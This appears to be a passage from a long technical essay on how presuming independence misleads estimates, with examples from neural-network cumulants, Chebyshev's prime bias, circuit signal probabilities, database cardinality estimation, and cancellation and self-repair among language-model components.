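Keeping only the first term of the Hermite expansion works when the covariance of two neurons' inputs is small. For a neuron paired with itself, that covariance is the variance of its input, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. If a ReLU's input has mean 0 and variance 1, the first term gives an output variance of 0.25, but the true variance is 0.34. This 27% error is the same at any width, and it carries over into the next layer's estimated means.

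The same thing happens in any higher cumulant that includes a neuron more than once. Wu and colleagues therefore use *power cumulants*. When neuron i's output appears twice alongside neuron j's, they expand the square of neuron i's output as a single quantity. The expansion then involves only different neurons, so it is accurate. When K, the highest order of cumulant they track, is odd, they also track one number for the whole layer, the sum of the cumulants of order K + 1 in which the neurons come in pairs. For K = 1, this is the total variance of the neurons.

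To find out whether these adjustments were necessary, they removed both and tested the algorithm on networks with four hidden layers. Without them, the squared error no longer fell as the networks got wider, and at width 256 the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

Testing at several widths helps explain why the reduced algorithm was worse, which a test at a single width could not have done. Errors from the weak dependence between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, so an error that doesn't shrink must come from a dependence that stays strong.

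### A bias in the primes

Explaining a gap between an estimate and the samples can take much longer than noticing it. Every prime except 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and presuming independence suggests an even split. In a letter of 1853, the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that remainder 3 seems to come up more often. Up to 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1. Up to a million, the counts are 39,322 and 39,175.

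The test described above would not have detected this. In 78,497 coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 280, and the lead here is only 147. It is more striking that remainder 3 is ahead at almost every stopping point, but even that is weak evidence, since one side often leads for most of a long series of coin tosses.

The squares of primes explain the lead. The square of any odd number leaves remainder 1, so the squares of odd primes all fall on the remainder-1 side. The theory predicts an even split in a weighted count, where a prime scores 1, the square of a prime scores 1/2, and higher powers score less. Up to a million, the squares of 167 odd primes add about 84 points to the remainder-1 side, so the totals balance only if the remainder-3 side has about 84 more primes. The actual lead varies around this figure.

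According to the center's 2022 paper, mathematicians probably did not recognize this argument until many decades after Chebyshev's letter. In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that remainder 3 is ahead about 99.59% of the time, on a scale that gives the numbers from 1,000 to 10,000 the same weight as those from 10,000 to 100,000. Their result depended on two unproved hypotheses, as *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (2025) recounts.

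One of them, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, has since been proved. It describes the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions, which encode how the primes divide among remainders. Each zero adds a wave to the running difference between the two sides, and the hypothesis limits how fast these waves can grow, so they don't swamp the bias. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis also covers the generalized version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked that part of the proof by computer, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

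*The centre of mass of the primes* (Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi, 2026), a paper from the same month, still assumes the other hypothesis, linear independence. Under this hypothesis, the frequencies of the waves have no exact arithmetic relationship to one another, so the waves behave like independent random variables. The 99.59% figure therefore still depends on a presumption of independence.

This assumption calls for some caution, because the corresponding hypothesis sometimes fails in a similar race among polynomials. *Ties in Function Field Prime Races* (2026) describes failures, found by Byungchul Cha, in which the bias points the opposite way. For ordinary primes, however, the existence of a bias doesn't depend entirely on the assumption. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* explains the bias without it, by using a weighted count of the primes.

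### Errors that samples do not reveal

A default estimate can pass the test and still be badly wrong about rare events. The chance that an event of probability p never occurs in N runs is about e^(−pN). If p is 1/(100N), the event is absent from all N runs about 99% of the time. When an event never occurs in N runs, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3/N with 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues note that sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/N. Sampling has an average squared error of about p/N, compared with p² for guessing zero.

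Rare events can also make a correct estimate look wrong. Suppose a quantity equals one million on one run in a million and 0 on all the others, so its average is 1. A thousand runs will almost certainly all give 0. The sample mean and the standard error will then both be 0, and the correct estimate of 1 will appear to be off by infinitely many standard errors.

Passing the test for one distribution of inputs is also weak evidence that the default is accurate for others. In the three-input circuit, gate P is the AND of gates A and S. When each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, A and S have zero covariance, so the default for P is exactly right and would pass with any number of samples. Biased bits make the covariance nonzero. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.1, the default for P is 3.4% and the truth is 9.9%.

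Finally, two errors can cancel. If X is a fair random bit, X times X averages 1/2 and X times (1 − X) is always 0. Presuming independence gives 1/4 for each product. A program that adds the two products has a default estimate of 1/2, which is correct, even though the estimate for each product is off by 1/4. If someone later removes one of the products, the estimate will be wrong.

Testing intermediate values as well as the final output can expose errors that cancel in the output. Each run computes those values anyway, so we can compare their averages with the default estimates and measure the covariance of any pair. However, a circuit with 1,000 gates has 499,500 pairs, and about 23,000 of them would fall beyond two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to five standard errors removes nearly all of these false alarms, but detecting a covariance of the same size then takes about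 six times as many samples. It takes less work to identify from the wiring which pairs are likely to be related and test only those.

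## Tracing inputs that several parts share

Two parts of a computation most often depend on each other because they read the same signal. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades in chip design, where they estimate how often each wire in a circuit carries a 1, and in databases, where they estimate how many rows each step of a query will return. Both groups start by presuming independence and have measured how far off the resulting estimates are.

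### Signals that split and meet again

The *signal probability* of a wire is the probability that it carries a 1. Chip designers use it to predict how much power a chip will draw and how well random tests will expose faults. A signal *fans out* when it feeds several gates. If two of its branches later meet at one gate, the circuit has *reconvergent fan-out*.

If a circuit has no reconvergent fan-out and its input bits are independent, one pass through the gates gives exact signal probabilities. Few real circuits avoid reconvergence, because designers reuse intermediate results instead of computing them twice. *DeepGate* (Li, Khan and colleagues, 2021) calls reconvergence inevitable and the main challenge in estimating signal probabilities.

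A small benchmark circuit called c17 shows the effect. It has five input bits, numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and six NAND gates, which output 0 only when both their inputs are 1. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026), a paper about a tool for designing low-energy circuits, compares the default estimate at each gate with the exact value over all 32 input combinations.

| Gate | Reads | Default estimate | True probability of a 1 |
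|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | inputs 1 and 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 11 | inputs 3 and 6 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 16 | input 2 and gate 11 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 19 | gate 11 and input 7 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 22 | gates 10 and 16 | 0.531 | 0.563 |
| 23 | gates 16 and 19 | 0.609 | 0.563 |

The estimate fails only at gates 22 and 23, where branches from a shared source meet. Input 3 reaches gate 22 through gate 10 and also through gates 11 and 16. Gate 11 reaches gate 23 through gate 16 and also through gate 19.

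The two errors have opposite signs, so no constant correction factor would fix both. Each NAND gate inverts its inputs, so the sign of the error depends on how many gates lie along each path. Both paths from gate 11 to gate 23 pass through one gate in between, so those two gates, 16 and 19, tend to agree. Input 3 passes through one gate on one path to gate 22 and two on the other, so gates 10 and 16 tend to disagree.

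### Exact corrections

Kenneth Parker and Edward McCluskey published one of the earliest exact methods in 1975, according to a review of earlier work by Marculescu, Marculescu and Pedram, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Dependencies During Switching Activity Analysis*. The idea is to write each gate's output as a polynomial in the input bits. A NAND gate with inputs x and y computes 1 − xy, so in c17

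gate 10 = 1 − x₁x₃

gate 16 = 1 − x₂(1 − x₃x₆) = 1 − x₂ + x₂x₃x₆.

Gate 22 needs the average of their product, which expands to

1 − x₂ − x₁x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₆ − x₁x₂x₃²x₆.

The last term contains x₃² because both gates depend on input 3. A bit equals its own square, so we can replace x₃² with x₃. Every term is then a product of different, independent bits, and we can substitute 1/2 for each bit. The full product averages 14/32, so gate 22 outputs 1 with probability exactly 18/32. If we substitute 1/2 before replacing x₃², we count input 3 twice in the last term. That term then comes out as 1/32 instead of 1/16, which accounts for the whole error in the default estimate of 17/32 for gate 22.

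We can get the same answer by *conditioning* on the shared signal, which means calculating the probability separately for each of its values. If input 3 is 0, gate 10 always outputs 1 and gate 16 does so half the time, so both are 1 with probability 1/2. If input 3 is 1, the two gates output 1 with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4. With input 3 fixed, the gates have nothing in common, so we can multiply these to get 3/8. The average of the two cases is 7/16, or 14/32. We only have to redo the gates between the split and the point where the branches meet.

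Choosing the right signal to condition on can reduce the number of cases. For gate 23, conditioning on gate 11 takes only two cases, whereas conditioning on inputs 3 and 6 takes four. Gate 11 is enough because it is the only link between gates 16 and 19. When there are other links, conditioning on one signal removes only part of the error. In the three-input circuit from the first section, conditioning on the shared gate S changes the estimate from 0.469 to 0.188, but the true value is 0.25.

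Both methods become impractical when a circuit has many shared signals. Conditioning on 20 of them takes about a million cases, and the polynomial can grow as fast. A fast method that worked on every circuit would also determine whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is an NP-complete problem. *Soft-Error Tolerance Analysis and Optimization of Nanometer Circuits* (2007) describes the same obstacle for a related quantity, the chance that a glitch at one gate reaches an output. Reconvergent fan-out turns this from an easy calculation into an NP-complete one, so the paper's tool simulates the circuit on 10,000 random inputs instead.

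### Cheaper corrections

One alternative is to compute a range instead of a single estimate. The *cutting algorithm* disconnects all but one branch of a shared signal and lets each cut branch have any probability from 0 to 1. The remaining circuit has no reconvergence, so the ranges are easy to carry forward. Jacob Savir, Gary Ditlow and Paul Bardell proposed the algorithm in 1984 but could not show that it always gave correct results. Markowsky proved that it does in *Bounding Signal Probabilities in Combinational Circuits* (1987). If we cut the branch from input 3 to gate 11 in c17, the probability for gate 22 must lie between 0.438 and 0.625. This range contains the true value, but the default estimate was already only 0.03 away from it.

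Another approach, which Ercolani and colleagues published in 1992, keeps one number for each pair of signals. For signals X and Y, this *correlation coefficient* is

C(X, Y) = P(X and Y are both 1) / (P(X)·P(Y)).

The coefficient for a pair of signals equals 1 when they are independent, and it carries the same information as their covariance. For three signals, the method multiplies the three probabilities by the three pairwise coefficients. In c17, gates 10 and 11 have a coefficient of 10/9, and carrying it through gate 16 gives the exact answer for gate 22.

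The method gives wrong probabilities when several signals are strongly related. For example, three copies of one fair bit are all 1 with probability 1/2. Each pair has a coefficient of 2, so the formula gives 1/8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1. Four copies have six pairs, so the formula gives 1/16 × 2⁶ = 4, which is not a valid probability.

Marculescu and colleagues corrected this by raising the product of the coefficients to the power 2/n, where n is the number of signals. The new formula gives 1/2 for any number of copies. They derived it by assuming that once we fix any one of the signals, the others are roughly independent. However, the new formula corrects less when only one pair of signals is related. At gate 22, it would remove only about two-thirds of the error.

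### How accurate the corrected estimates are

Marculescu and colleagues tested pairwise corrections on standard benchmark circuits. They estimated each wire's *switching activity*, the probability that its value changes from one clock cycle to the next, and compared the estimates with simulation. They first used the plain product of the pairwise coefficients, without the 2/n power. They also tried a shortcut that tracks correlations across only four levels of gates and treats more distant signals as independent. The table gives results for four of the circuits with pseudorandom inputs.

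| Circuit | Mean error, no limit | Time | Mean error, four levels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C432 | 0.013 | 30 s | 0.028 | 12 s |
| C1355 | 0.003 | 62 s | 0.004 | 4 s |
| C3540 | 0.028 | 491 s | 0.031 | 61 s |
| C6288 | 0.020 | 616 s | 0.014 | 29 s |

On C6288, the slowest of the four, the shortcut was 21 times faster and slightly more accurate. It doubled the mean error on C432, where it saved the least time.

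Correlated inputs caused much larger errors. Marculescu and colleagues drove a small circuit called f51m with an 8-bit counter, whose successive values follow a fixed pattern. They handled reconvergence inside the circuit exactly but treated the input bits as independent, both of one another and from one cycle to the next. Fewer than 20% of the nodes then had an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. When they also tracked the input correlations, every node did. Inspecting the wiring reveals sharing inside a circuit but not that its inputs come from a counter. When counters drove the larger benchmark circuits, the 2/n power made a big difference to some of them. It lowered the mean error on C432 from 0.106 to 0.023, but raised it on C499 from 0.039 to 0.042.

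Thornton's tool estimates the energy a circuit uses from how often each gate fires, which happens when all the gate's controls are 1. Presuming independent, unbiased controls gave an error of 26 to 28% compared with simulation of the finished circuits, with estimates too high for some circuits and too low for others. Instead of correcting this presumption, the tool can use firing probabilities measured by simulation, which reduced the error to 1%.

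The same tool has an intermediate option that tracks the exact joint distribution of all the signals that later gates still use. The table of joint probabilities doubles with each added signal. When the table would become too large, the tool treats the signal whose last use is furthest ahead as independent of the rest. It adds the resulting error to a running total, which gives each estimate an upper limit on its error.

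### Neural networks that estimate signal probabilities

Since 2021, several groups have trained neural networks to predict signal probabilities from a circuit's diagram. Li and colleagues converted every circuit to AND and NOT gates, simulated each one on up to 100,000 random inputs, and trained the network to reproduce the results. To help the network handle reconvergence, they added a direct link from each point where a signal splits to the gate where its branches meet. This lowered the mean error on test circuits from 0.0234 to 0.0204.

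The links made only a modest difference on average, perhaps because the network had already learned some of the effects of reconvergence from the simulations. The full network did best on Arbiter, a large circuit that repeats the same units many times and has a lot of reconvergence. Its mean error there was 0.007, compared with 0.028 for the best older network design. On four other large circuits, the reduction in error was between 25 and 30%.

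Later designs were meant for larger circuits, and *DeepGate4* (2025) describes one for circuits with millions or even billions of gates. In *CircuitGate*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these networks on three collections of circuits. The original DeepGate had a mean error between 0.08 and 0.16, DeepGate4 between 0.015 and 0.056, and CircuitGate between 0.014 and 0.046.

CircuitGate finds shared inputs by listing, in a single pass, the circuit inputs that can reach each gate. Wherever two signals meet, it compares their lists. Building these lists and its other features took 14 seconds for a circuit with about 526,000 nodes. Overlapping lists show only that two signals could be related, since their covariance may still be zero. During training, Zhang and colleagues also penalize predictions that no form of dependence could produce. If an AND gate's inputs are 1 with probabilities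 p and q, the probability that its output is 1 must lie between p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q.

These errors are comparable to or larger than those of sampling. For a signal that is 1 about half the time, 400 random runs give a mean error of about 0.02, and the error is smaller for signals that are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Simulation is therefore enough for anyone who needs only the signal probabilities of one circuit. Li and colleagues chose signal probability mainly as a training exercise, to teach a network a general description of each gate that is useful for other design tasks.

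### Multiplying fractions in a database

A database can usually answer a query in many ways, and a program called the *query planner* chooses among them. The choice depends mostly on how many rows each step will produce, which is called the step's *cardinality*. To estimate the fraction of rows that meet several conditions at once, a typical planner multiplies the fractions that meet each condition.

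Suppose a table has 1,000,000 customers. One in 100 lives in a certain city, and one in 1,000 has a certain postcode, which lies entirely inside that city. For a query that asks for both, the default estimate is

1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 10 rows.

The true number is 1,000, because everyone with the postcode lives in the city. The shared input is the customer's address, which determines both columns. Conditioning on the postcode corrects the estimate. The fraction of rows with the postcode that are in the city is 1, so the estimate becomes 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1 = 1,000.

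Further conditions of the same kind make the default estimate worse. If the query also requires a telephone area code that covers exactly this city, the default estimate falls to 0.1 rows, but the true number is still 1,000.

The error matters because the best plan for 10 rows may be a bad one for 1,000. Looking up each customer's orders separately is quick for 10 customers, but for a large number, reading the whole table of orders once can be much faster.

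### The Join Order Benchmark

By 2015, much academic work on query planning was about how to search for the best plan, and took the row estimates as given. In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues tested those estimates, mainly for *joins*, which combine matching rows from two tables, such as movies and their actors.

They used the movie database IMDB, split into 21 tables, and wrote 113 queries by hand, which became known as the Join Order Benchmark. For every intermediate result, they compared each system's estimate with the true count. A blog post about the study, *How good are query optimizers, really?* (2017), lists the systems as PostgreSQL, HyPer and three unnamed commercial products.

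Every system made large errors, which grew rapidly with the number of joins. Estimates for the larger combinations were often wrong by a factor of ten or more. Leis (2015), in *Experimental evaluation of PostgreSQL's query optimizer*, told PostgreSQL's developers that its estimates were generally no worse than those of the major commercial systems.

To find out how much the errors mattered, Leis and colleagues modified PostgreSQL to replace its estimates with the true counts. Most queries ran at about the same speed, but a substantial fraction became much faster. With the original estimates, roughly 10% of the queries did not finish in a reasonable time. Errors in the cost model, which converts row counts into running time, mattered far less.

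Earlier tests had not exposed the problem because they used artificial data. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the study, explains that the standard benchmarks generated their data from simple random rules. In one benchmark, each order contains between 1 and 7 items, with every number equally likely. Such data has little of the correlation in real data, so it fit the planners' assumptions and they performed well. In the movie database, by contrast, films made in France are much more likely than average to have actors born in Paris. This correlation spans two tables, so statistics about either table alone cannot capture it.

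### What changed in ten years

The retrospective qualifies one of the original findings. On the Join Order Benchmark, planners increasingly underestimate the number of rows as joins are added, but they increasingly overestimate it on SQLStorm, a newer and much larger set of queries written by language models. As in c17, no constant correction would work for both sets of queries.

Leis and colleagues also describe several attempts at better estimates:

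- **Learned estimators.** Some learn from past queries and others from the data itself. Independent studies confirm that they are more accurate on benchmarks, but industry has not widely adopted them. They are expensive to train and run, adapt poorly when the data changes, and fail unpredictably.
- **Guaranteed upper limits.** These are safe, like the ranges from the cutting algorithm, but ordinary estimates are often closer to the truth.
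- **Sampling.** Leis, Radke and colleagues, in *Cardinality Estimation Done Right*, used a database's existing indexes to sample the results of joins. This significantly improved both the estimates and overall performance on real data.
- **Adjusting during the query.** Some systems now reorder certain joins after seeing how many rows actually arrive. This has become increasingly common, and it doesn't require an accurate estimate in advance.

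IBM's Learning Optimizer project tried a fifth idea, recording true row counts and using them in later plans. This sometimes led to worse choices, because correcting one estimate can make the planner switch to a plan whose estimate is still wrong. Database researchers call this "fleeing from knowledge to ignorance". Suppose the recorded count for the city and postcode conditions is 1,000 rows. Another plan might begin with a different pair of related conditions, for which the planner still has a default estimate of 10. The second plan now looks faster, even if those conditions really give 50,000 rows.

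### Why the two fields use different corrections

A chip designer can find every place where signals reconverge by reading the wiring, and can then correct the independence assumption pair by pair. A database query doesn't show which columns are related, so the query planner has to use the data to find which pairs need correcting. A table with 100 columns has 4,950 pairs of columns, and correlations between tables add many more. This may be why sampling and adjusting during the query have worked better for databases than more elaborate formulas.

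Errors also accumulate differently, because each one can shrink as it passes through later gates. Suppose the estimate for one input of an AND gate is off by 0.1, and the other input is independent and is 1 half the time. The output estimate is off by only 0.05. After four such gates, the error is less than 0.01. Each reconvergence can add a new error, but the old ones fade. This helps explain why Marculescu and colleagues could ignore correlations beyond four levels with little loss of accuracy.

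A planner compares plans by the ratio of their costs, so the factor by which an estimate is wrong matters. Multiplying the estimate and the true count by the same fraction leaves that factor unchanged. If each of five joins also makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2, the final estimate is 32 times too low. Relative error also matters in a circuit when the quantity of interest is a very small probability. Four AND gates in a row reduce an error of 0.1 to about 0.006, but if the true probability is 0.001, the error is still about six times the true probability.

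## Looking for cancelling and duplicated computations

Two parts of a computation that share an input are usually only somewhat related. In the extreme case, they compute the same thing, or one exactly undoes the other. The default estimate for their combination can then be wrong by any factor, even when the estimate for each part is correct.

### Copies and opposites

Suppose f and g are two parts of a program, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we presume that they are independent, f − g has variance 2, because the variances of independent quantities add even when we subtract one from the other. But if g is f computed a second time, f − g is always 0. The general formula is

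Var(f − g) = Var(f) + Var(g) − 2·Cov(f, g),

and here the omitted covariance is 1, the largest it can be.

| Quantity | Default variance | True variance if g is a copy of f |
|---|---|---|
| f or g alone | 1 | 1 |
| f − g | 2 | 0 |
| f + g | 2 | 4 |
| Average of 100 copies of f | 0.01 | 1 |

Testing f and g separately won't show that they compute the same thing, because samples of each would match its default mean and variance. This may not be obvious from the code either, since one part might compute a² − b² and the other (a + b)(a − b).

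The last row of the table matters most for rare events. Suppose f follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The default treats the 100 parts as independent, so their average has a standard deviation of 0.1 and exceeds 3 with probability about 10⁻¹⁹⁷. If all 100 parts are copies, their average is f, which exceeds 3 with probability about 0.001.

Much weaker relations also matter. If the parts are jointly Gaussian and every pair has a correlation of only 0.05, the variance of the average is about 0.06, six times the default. The probability that the average exceeds 3 is then about 5 × 10⁻³⁵, more than 10¹⁶⁰ times the default.

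### Relations that no pair reveals

The variance of a sum depends only on the variances and covariances of its terms, so using the exact covariances always corrects an estimate of that variance that presumed independence. It may not correct an estimate of the average of a product of three or more terms.

The three bits from the first section are an example. If a and b are fair random bits and c = a XOR b, there are four equally likely cases:

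| a | b | c | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every covariance is zero, so we estimate the probability that all three are 1 as 1/8 whether or not we track covariances, but the true probability is 0.

If c were the opposite of a XOR b, every pair would have the same distribution as before, but all three bits would be 1 with probability 1/4. So even knowing everything about the pairs, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1/4. The Alignment Research Center mentions guessing about triples from pairs as an example of why it is hard to generalize the presumption of independence coherently.

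Tracking larger groups still misses relations that involve more variables than the groups contain. Suppose a tenth bit records whether the sum of nine random bits is odd. Any nine of the ten bits are independent, so an estimate that tracks all cumulants up to the ninth order misses the relation. Tracking every group also takes a lot of computation, since a circuit with 1,000 gates already has about 166 million groups of three. The center's 2022 paper suggests using less computation by tracking only the particular parities that matter for the circuit, but someone still has to find them.

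### Small errors in large cancelling terms

Even when we know that two quantities nearly cancel, a small error in their estimated covariance can cause a large relative error in the estimated variance of their difference. If f and g each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.99, f − g has variance 0.02. If we estimate the covariance as 0.98, an error of about 1%, we get a variance of 0.04, twice the true value. If we estimate it as 1.01, we get a negative variance, which is impossible.

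Language models contain many sums with large opposing terms. Most are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. A layer usually contains several attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP. The final total determines a score, or *logit*, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. We can therefore calculate how much each component adds to or subtracts from a token's score.

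Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured cancellation in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution, so those in its favor added up to eight times the net. An error of 1% in every term could therefore change the net by up to 15%. Cancellation was far more severe in the inputs to individual components. About a dozen upstream components accounted for 90% of a component's net input, but it took many thousands to account for 90% of the sum of the inputs' absolute values.

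Independent terms with random signs also largely cancel, so these ratios do not show that the components are related. The model that Oskin studied most closely has about 46,000 components. If they all contributed equal amounts with random signs, the sum of their absolute values would be about 200 times the typical size of their net sum. The measured ratio was about 40. To find relationships between components, we have to compare the measured cancellation with what we would expect if the components were independent.

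### Layers that undo earlier layers

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for seven families of language model in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the running total. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the families, the vectors from neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2 over some 100,000 tokens of text. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

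The similarity between two independent random vectors with 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations below zero. This comparison overstates how unusual such a similarity is, because real layers use some directions more than others, which makes chance alignment more likely. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also made random pairs from each layer's real outputs. Compared with these pairs, a typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations below the mean.

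They then changed one layer's contribution to see whether the next layer responded. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and the response was roughly proportional to the change. In some directions the next layer reversed the change completely, while in others it reinforced the change by about half.

For two unit vectors, a similarity of −0.2 lowers the squared length of their sum from the default of 2 to 1.6, so the default is only modestly wrong. It is much less accurate in the directions that the next layer fully reverses, where a change in the first layer has almost no net effect.

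Cancellation also occurs inside individual attention heads. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it can read. *Contribution Weights* reports that the first token's vector points slightly against the others, with a similarity of about −0.2. Putting more weight on the first token therefore shrinks the output until that token's contribution and the others' combined contribution come closest to balancing. Beyond that weight, the output grows.

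Training creates at least some of these relations. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between neighboring layers after 5% of training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a similar development in models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. When a sentence repeats one of two names and the other is the right continuation, some heads in the trained models lower the repeated name's score. This suppression develops later in training than the copying that raises the score. An estimate that works well for a network's random starting weights can therefore get worse as the network learns.

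### What happens when a component is removed

Researchers found much of the early evidence for these relations by removing components. Since contributions add, the simplest prediction is that removing a component changes a token's score by that component's own contribution, called its *direct effect*. This presumes that the removal does not change what later components contribute.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. To remove a layer, they replaced its output with the output it gave on a different prompt. The score usually fell by less than predicted. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss.

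Later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top token's score, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. An earlier hypothesis had attributed such compensation to dropout.

Removal alone cannot distinguish a cancellation from a backup. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two small formulas in which the output is x plus a correction:

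- **Erasure.** The correction is always −x, so the output is always 0.
- **Self-repair.** The correction is 0 while x has its normal value. If someone removes x, the correction takes that value instead, so the output stays the same.

Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases. We can tell them apart by reading the correction during a normal run, when it is −x in the first case and 0 in the second.

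Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads while models processed ordinary text, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They give an example of partial erasure, in which an early component adds x to a score and a later one responds by adding −0.7x. Together they contribute 0.3x, so removing the early component lowers the score by only that much. If x has variance 1, presuming independence gives a variance of 1.49 for the sum, while the true variance is 0.09.

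In their experiments, compensation was partial and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the loss. Some of it came from normalization, a step that rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure rough. A few neurons in later MLP layers also contributed a lot, but different neurons did so on different prompts.

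They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They weakened this signal in steps until it was gone, then reversed it, while measuring 81 later components. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of the 68 pushed against the signal. On this account, these 52 *counterweights* always oppose the signal, and removing it only releases them.

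The weights also helped predict which responses would be strong, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the experiments cover only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity.

A counterweight that is always active normally has a nonzero covariance with the signal it opposes, so tracking that covariance can correct the estimate. On inputs where a backup stays at zero, it has no covariance to track, but leaving it out doesn't change the average over those inputs either. The backup matters on rare inputs where the main component fails, or after someone modifies the network.

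A model can contain both kinds of response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one after another. As the removals continued, the backup heads contributed more, while the heads that had been suppressing copied words almost stopped doing so.

### Why single removals miss copies

Suppose a program outputs 1 if either of two identical parts outputs 1. Removing one part changes nothing, and neither does removing the other, so both appear unnecessary. Removing both changes the result. We can measure what the single removals miss with an *interaction*:

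Interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second.

To test whether two parts of a computation interact, we can measure the effect of removing both and subtract the effects of removing each one alone. Like covariance, this difference measures what is left after we account for each part separately. But if there are three copies of a part, removing any two still has no effect because the third remains, so testing every pair would miss the copies, just as testing each part alone would.

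Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-documented case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model reads that Mary and John go to a store and that John gives a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". It favors the right name by an average of 2.57 logits on sentences like this. Three attention heads help write that name, but removing all three reduces the margin only to 2.29. When they are removed, eight backup heads roughly triple their total contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

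They also proved that measuring each component separately in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because the two can have the same activity and the same lack of effect when removed. They instead remove the known heads first and then measure how much each remaining head's effect increases. This change equals the sum of all the head's interactions with the removed heads, including those that involve several at once, so they don't have to test every combination.

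The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed three different heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's success rate fell to about 40%, so using it requires knowing which components to remove first. Results were weaker on a wider set of tasks, where the scores agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

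Some effects appear only when several heads are removed together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports 50 sets of two or more heads where removing the whole set produced a chosen effect, but removing any one of its heads alone did not.

Not every search finds a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the connections that models use to represent whether something is alive, then repeating the search that had found them. The second search found no strong, compact backup, although it could have missed one spread across many connections.

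### Comparing internal signals

The simplest way to find copies is to run the computation on random inputs and record the value of every part. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, and exact opposites −1. To find exact copies without comparing every pair, we can sort the parts by their recorded values, which puts identical lists of values next to each other.

Matching lists do not prove that two parts are identical, because random runs can miss rare inputs on which the parts differ. Comparing parts two at a time also misses the three-bit relation, which doesn't show up in any pair, and backups that stay inactive during the runs.

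For approximate copies, the result depends on how similar two computations must be to count as copies. This problem arises with sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's internal signals as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends looking for features that point in similar directions and tend to be active together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) measures the overlap between two features as the number of inputs on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. For the image model CLIP, about 1,700 features had an overlap above 0.5 with a neighboring feature. If each of two features is active on 1% of inputs, an overlap of 0.5 means that both are active on 0.67% of inputs, 67 times the 0.01% we would estimate by presuming independence.

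Some of this duplication may come from the autoencoder itself. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) counts features whose cosine similarity to another feature exceeds 0.9. One change to the autoencoder's design reduced the share of such features by more than half at one setting. Duplicate features are therefore weak evidence that the network computes something twice.

### Testing sums as well as parts

Measuring the variance of a sum can reveal many relations between its terms at once. For example, the average of 100 copies of a variable with variance 1 also has variance 1, but presuming the copies are independent gives an estimate of 0.01. Fifty runs are more than enough to show the difference, since they usually measure a variance to within about 20%.

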